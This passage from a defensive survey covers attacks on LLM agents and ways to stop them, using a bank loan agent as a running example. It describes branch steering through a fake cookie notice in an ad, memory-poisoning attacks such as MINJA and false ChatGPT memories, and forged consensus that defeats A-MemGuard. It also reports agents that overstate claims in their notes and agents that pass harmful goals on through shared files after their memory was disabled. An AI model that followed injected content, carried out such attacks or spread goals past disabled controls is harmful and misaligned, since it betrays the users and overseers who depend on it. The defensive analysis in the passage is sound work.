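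AgentSys also wouldn't reliably stop the payment to the new account, because its checker reviews only workers' calls. In the loan officer's case, a worker would return the attacker's account number as a valid value, and the main agent would make the payment itself. A bank using AgentSys would therefore still need a rule about where account numbers may come from.

### False values can still choose the outcome

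A more general limit is that some tasks depend on untrusted data. The loan agent's main job is to recommend approvals using payslips, bank statements and employers' websites, all of which are untrusted because they come from outside the bank. If a rule stops untrusted data from affecting approvals, the agent can't recommend any. An exception for salaries would also let forged ones through, and only a fact check can catch those.

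A fixed plan has the same weakness wherever it contains a choice. Suppose the program recommends approval if the reading model answers yes to "Does the applicant earn enough?" The answer can't carry an instruction, but a fraudster who gets the model to answer yes still gets the recommendation.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The researchers applied CaMeL's design, without its rules on data, to agents that control a computer screen. A typical plan includes a step to find a cookie notice and click on it. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The reading model returned the fake notice's position, and the agent, following its plan exactly, clicked through to a website the attacker had chosen.

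One defence compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, which stopped the fake notice in some kinds of advertisement but not others. The other asked a second model to confirm what the first model had found. It couldn't reliably catch fake notices without rejecting too many real ones, and advertisements with specially altered pixels also got past it.

Origin labels are harder to use here. A rule can limit who may receive a payment, but "click at this position" has no fixed meaning, because the same click might log in or delete a file.

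### Judgment integrity

A text can also influence a decision without containing an instruction or a false figure. Suppose a café owner applies for a business loan and the agent reads her online reviews. A rival has posted, "Everyone round here knows this place is finished." The program was already set to read the reviews, and the reading model returns a rating from 1 to 5, as it should. If the post lowers that rating from 4 to 2, the rival has affected the loan even though every mechanism described so far has worked correctly.

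Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define a condition that rules this out. They call it judgment integrity:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the outside data the agent has to read, and J is the agent's decision. δ is text that wouldn't change the answer of someone who reasoned correctly, and ⊕ means adding it to the data. The condition requires the decision to be the same with and without any such δ. One of their examples is a paper that calls itself the best work in its field. The boast doesn't make the research any better, so it shouldn't raise the score an agent gives the paper.

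Judgment integrity is one of four conditions that Qu and colleagues think a secure agent must meet together. The others are that its actions trace back to the user's instructions, that data goes only where it is allowed, and that tools do only what they are described as doing. They credit CaMeL with fully meeting the conditions on instructions and data, but not with protecting judgment.

Of the eleven defences rated, none fully met the condition on judgment, five met it partly and six did not meet it at all. The five look for suspicious text or remove it, which helps only if they recognise the manipulation. The ratings come from reading how each defence works, not from attacking it, so they don't show how often manipulation succeeds.

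Qu and colleagues explain why this condition is much harder to meet than the others. An agent can choose its tools without reading a review, but it has to read reviews to judge a café's reputation, so the hostile text is part of the evidence.

The condition is also incomplete as a definition of good judgment. An agent that refuses every application satisfies it, so the condition has to be combined with a measure of accuracy. Someone also has to decide which text is irrelevant. "This place is finished" seems easy to classify, but a false claim that the café failed a hygiene inspection is harder, because it would matter a great deal if it were true. An agent that ignored all such claims would be useless, so it has to check them.

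The bank can't prove that its agent meets the condition, but it can look for violations. It could take 200 past applications, add an irrelevant sentence of praise or criticism to each, and count how many recommendations change. It should also run the original applications twice, because a model's answers can vary even when the input is the same. If 14 recommendations change with the added sentence and 6 change without it, the sentence probably affected about 8 of the 200 recommendations, or 4%. This result applies only to the sentences the bank tested.

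### Can isolated agents do open-ended work?

The main objection to these designs is that they take away what makes an agent useful. If a user asks an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox, nobody can write the plan before reading the inbox. Eleven researchers who propose such designs accept this, writing in a paper that the designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). Costa and colleagues found that 44% of banking tasks and 43% of workplace chat tasks in AgentDojo need steps that depend on what the agent reads.

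One reply is that good planning can anticipate more than people might expect. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write branches for situations the agent might meet on screen, such as a browser that is already open. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The isolated agent kept up to 57% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's usual performance, but it needed up to five attempts at each task. On its first attempt, it solved only 28% of the same tasks. These results are encouraging for routine work, but they also show how much performance an agent loses when it can't see the screen before planning.

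A better approach is to let permissions vary with the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to isolated agents because it counts a blocked action as a failure while letting the undefended agent act freely. In practice, many companies require a person to approve every consequential action, and labels can show which approvals are unnecessary.

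The PRUDENTIA agent builds on FIDES and takes the rules into account when it plans. It can also ask a person to approve a piece of data instead of each action. For example, if a colleague's email lists ten small jobs and the user confirms that the email is genuine, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

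| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 instead of 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% instead of 75.7%).

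These counts assume that people always make the right decision, and Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to later work. Approving a whole email is convenient but riskier than approving one action, because if the user overlooks an eleventh job that an attacker has added to the list, the agent can also do that job without asking.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes making an agent's permissions depend on everything it has done so far. Reading a customer database and emailing someone outside the company may each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the database could leak customer data. Each rule takes the agent's identity, its past steps, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. They warn that a busy reviewer may approve requests without reading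 them, so the rules should decide when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

The bank could base the agent's permissions on each request. If an officer asks for a summary of an application, the agent needs no access to payments. If she asks it to pay out a loan, it needs permission for one payment, of the approved amount, to the account on file. If she asks it to deal with whatever customers have written in about, it would draft its proposed actions, and she would have to approve each payment.

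## Checking data that is stored and used again

Permissions set for one request limit what bad data can do during that request, but the agent may save what it read. Chu describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later, without anything looking unusual at either point.

### One false note, four routes

Suppose the loan agent reads a news page that confuses Harbour Foods, a sound employer, with a bankrupt company of a similar name. The agent refuses the applicant and saves a note: "Harbour Foods may be insolvent." The error can then spread in four ways:

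| Route | What happens next | What remains if the bank deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent retrieves the note for the next Harbour Foods applicant, refuses her too and saves that refusal as a precedent | The precedent |
| Shared store | The bank's mortgage agent finds the note in a common file on employers | Mortgage refusals and summaries of the file |
| Message | The loan agent tells the fraud agent about the insolvency without naming the web page | The fraud agent's own notes |
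| Training logs | The refusals become labels in next year's training set | A model that has learned to refuse Harbour Foods staff |

An agent's notes can also state a user's claim more confidently than the user did, for example by changing "may be insolvent" to "is insolvent" without any new evidence. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Mao and colleagues in which agents sometimes overstated claims in this way.

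Attackers can use the same routes. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers used prompt injection to write false entries into ChatGPT's long-term memory. OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw. The case was a demonstration and doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

### Limiting what the agent may write

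The simplest check is to restrict who can add entries, but the agent itself writes most of its memory, so an attacker may only need to talk to it. Chu reports that one attack, MINJA, planted its records 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. Write permissions therefore have to depend on where the content came from as well as which program is saving it.

*Before It Persists* proposes separating evidence from belief. An agent may store any observation as evidence, but the system promotes it to belief only if it has enough support from independent sources and doesn't conflict with other entries. The Harbour Foods note would stay in the evidence store until a second source, such as the company register, confirmed it.

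People can also approve entries, but this takes a lot of time. If the agent saved five notes for each of the bank's 400 daily applications, and a reviewer spent two minutes on each note, the reviews would take about 67 hours of staff time a day. The bank would have time to review only the notes that are about to become beliefs.

### Keeping the source with each note

The origin labels in FIDES don't survive a write to memory, according to Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*. If an agent summarises an untrusted web page and saves the summary, a later session sees only a note by the agent. Their system keeps the label:

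1. When the agent saves an entry, the software records who wrote it, how trusted it is and which earlier entries influenced it. It signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. It gives each link to an earlier entry a weight for the strength of the influence.
3. If the link to an untrusted entry is strong enough, the new entry becomes untrusted too.
4. Before a sensitive action, such as sending an email, the software checks the entries behind it and refuses if any of them descends from an untrusted source. The agent can still read those entries for other purposes.

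In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, signatures alone stopped one kind and the full system stopped all three. Because the script fixed both the attacks and the weights, this result mainly confirms that the rules work as designed. In live trials with GPT-5.3-Codex, an undefended agent took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs, while a defended agent never did. With so few runs, the defended agent's true rate could still be as high as 16%. The basic operations take less than a millisecond each, though asking a second model to estimate the weights would add a model call.

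Long chains are a weak point. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous link's weight. With a threshold of 0.3, the fourth link (0.31) still passes on the label, but the fifth (0.22) doesn't. After five rounds of summarising, the false note would look trustworthy.

Like CaMeL and FIDES, the system controls an agent's actions more than its conclusions, so the loan agent could still read that Harbour Foods is insolvent and recommend refusing the loan.

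### Comparing a note with related ones

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, check memories against each other when the agent retrieves them:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the task, four by default.
2. For each memory separately, a model works out what the agent would do if it relied on that memory.
3. A judge model summarises the common line of reasoning and compares each result with it. The system drops any memory whose result doesn't fit.
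4. The system stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". If the agent's final plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise the plan.

Suppose three notes about Harbour Foods record that salaries arrived on time and one records that the company is insolvent. Three of the system's four lines of reasoning lead it to accept the applicant's income, so it drops the fourth.

Wei and colleagues report that the method cuts attack success by over 95%. That matches their figures for the retrieval stage on health-record tasks, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. More attacks succeeded when measured by the final result:

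| Model and search method | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Accuracy on ordinary tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

Token use on these tasks rose from 3,600 to 7,800. Retrieving eight memories instead of four cut the attack's final success rate from 36% to 4% in one setup, but each extra memory needs its own line of reasoning. On a different benchmark, where the attacker planted memories through ordinary queries, the attack's success rate fell from about two thirds to about a quarter.

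*MemForm* (2026) notes that consensus is undefined when there is only one record, so its adapted version of A-MemGuard skips the consensus check in that case. The first note about any employer would therefore go unchecked.

A majority can also be wrong. Karamchandani and colleagues defeated the check by adding false entries that cited each other until they formed the consensus. The loan agent could create a false consensus by accident, since each refusal based on the false note adds another note that agrees with it. And if Harbour Foods really did fail last week, the one accurate note would be the outlier. When notes conflict about a fact that can change suddenly, the bank should have the agent look for new evidence instead of letting a vote settle it.

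Planted groups of entries may be easier to recognise by how they arrived than by their content. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated attacks show up in metadata, which existing defences ignore. For example, twelve notes about one employer from a single account within an hour would be suspicious even if each was plausible.

Karamchandani and colleagues instead score entries for signs of forgery. Their filter cut an attack's success rate from as high as 100% to as low as 0%, and it flagged none of 326 genuine entries. But with a sample that size, the true false positive rate could still be almost 1%, and they left testing against attackers who know about the filter for future work.

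### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits the damage from an unnoticed error in a note. If three Harbour Foods employees apply each week and the note expires after 30 days, the error affects about 13 applications.

As in any freshness check, an entry's age should be measured from when someone last confirmed the fact. Many memory systems keep entries that agents use often or used recently, and Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that this can preserve harmful entries while discarding good ones. If every refusal renewed the Harbour Foods note, it would never expire. Expiry also has a drawback when the note is right, because the agent has to look the fact up again.

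*MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores the results of checks with each memory and uses them to retire stale or conflicting entries. It beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. It also uses the check results in other ways, such as merging and ranking entries, so the gain can't be credited to retiring entries alone.

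### Deleting everything that came from a bad source

Once the bank learns that the news page was wrong, it should remove the note and whatever the agent derived from it. Few systems do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that most "forgetting" only ranks old entries lower, so some queries can still retrieve them. Even where users can delete an entry, summaries based on it remain.

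In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) present LinEra, a system that can make those copies unreadable. They designed it for privacy, so that an agent can forget what a user told it. LinEra treats everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as that memory's parents, and calculates the memory's encryption key from the parents' keys. Destroying a source's key makes every memory descended from it unreadable, even in backups.

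In a test of LinEra, researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had a 7-billion-parameter model write the agent's memory, and then asked the system to forget the secrets. Someone with all the files and current keys could recover 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own key, and none with LinEra.

The cost is that many harmless memories disappear too. If a memory draws on f messages and the system forgets a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. When 1% of messages go, a memory based on four of them has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on a hundred has a 37% chance. The measured results follow this pattern:

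| | Summaries of whole sessions | Notes on four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Memories lost when 1% of messages were forgotten | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer quality (F1) before | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer quality after | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer quality after rebuilding | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Rebuilding the summaries meant rewriting 169 sessions and took 19 minutes. Short notes were better on every measure here, so an agent that may have to forget things should write its memories from small pieces of text. Recording only the three most similar items as parents would also preserve more memories, but with session summaries it left traces of 13 of the 71 secrets.

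If a source turns out to be false, the bank could use LinEra's record of parents without the encryption. Destroying the text would remove the evidence of why the agent refused an applicant, which the bank needs to reopen her application. The bank could instead hide the affected notes from the agent, rebuild them from the remaining sources and list every decision for which the agent read one of them.

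Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage system can take back information that left it before the deletion, including information in messages to other agents and in training sets.

### Shared stores and messages between agents

An entry that is harmless in one agent's memory may do damage in a shared store, where other agents use it for different tasks. Lin and colleagues describe two systems that recheck entries. MAPLE-Guard checks an entry when it moves from private to shared memory and when another agent reuses it. Zep Agent Skills links each reusable procedure to the past runs that support it, and withdraws the procedure if someone deletes one of those runs. The bank could link the entries in its employer file to their sources in the same way, so that withdrawing the news page also withdraws every entry that depends on it.

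Messages between agents need the same information. The loan agent should send "one news page, read on 3 December, reports that Harbour Foods is insolvent; unconfirmed", and the fraud agent should treat this message like any other runtime input. Otherwise it may mistake the loan agent's repetition of the claim for a second source. Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on a group of agents that had been fed false information, and it raised the share of tasks the agents completed from 80% to 95%.

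Das and colleagues (whose work Lin and colleagues also review) gave agents harmful goals and disabled their memory, but some of the agents still passed the goals on through shared files. The bank should therefore apply its write rules to every file its agents can edit.

### From logs back into training

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a loop that runs from data to model, agent and action, and back to new data. The bank closes this loop if it trains next year's agent on this year's decisions.

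When an agent's logged decisions are reused as training data, its mistakes become labels too. Suppose officers wrongly refused 10% of good applicants from one district. An agent that copies this pattern and wrongly refuses another 5% of the remaining good applicants will wrongly refuse 14.5% in total. If a second agent learns only from the first one's log and adds new errors at the same rate, the figure rises to 18.8%. Real errors may partly cancel out, but not if they all run in the same direction and nobody corrects them.

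The false note would similarly cause every recent Harbour Foods application in the log to be labelled "refuse". Confident learning tends to miss consistent errors like this.

Some experimental evidence suggests that errors build up in this way. Wei and colleagues found that undefended agents became easier to mislead with each round of interaction, because they stored earlier bad results as precedents. In a study by Shang and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues summarise, an agent repeatedly turned its past work into written skills and learned new skills from the results. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, and also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

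Both experiments concern stored text, which someone can find and delete. No published experiment seems to have traced a false memory through an agent's logs into a newly trained model. Damage to the model would probably be harder to undo, because the bank would have to retrain it without the affected decisions.

Logs therefore need the same audits as any other training set, with a few additions:

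- Record which notes the agent had read before each decision, so that the bank can remove the affected labels when it withdraws a note.
- Mark whether a person or the agent made the decision.
- Have officers decide a random sample again without seeing the agent's answer, and compare the error rates for different groups.
- Wait before training on new logs. A delay of six months gives the bank time to discover false notes and see some repayments.

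A log can also carry hidden traits from the model that wrote it, which none of these steps would catch.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires data governance for the training, validation and test data of such systems. This includes checking for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially when a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens when a bank trains on its agent's logs.

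These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Credit assessment falls under the earlier date.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. If so, the most detailed checks happen before the agent has written any notes, and nobody has to examine what it gathers later.

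The Act's later duties partly address this criticism. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. If the system continues to learn, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into future inputs. The organisation using the system must monitor it and make sure that any input data that the organisation controls is relevant and representative.

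But this kind of monitoring might reveal the Harbour Foods error only after several wrongful refusals. The bank doesn't control the news page, and it is unclear whether an agent that writes notes without changing its weights "continues to learn". None of these duties clearly requires anyone to check a note before the agent relies on it. So the criticism seems right about memory, but too strong if it means that the Act ignores everything after deployment.

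An Australian government standard for public agencies is stricter about the data that models learn from than the data they read. *Statement 19* requires agencies to measure how representative a model's dataset is, keep training data separate from test data and manage bias. For generative AI, it recommends that they also build high-quality context data, such as the document collections that a system searches. The statement doesn't mention notes that an agent writes for itself, but if an agency trained a model on those notes, they would become part of the model's dataset and the mandatory checks would apply.
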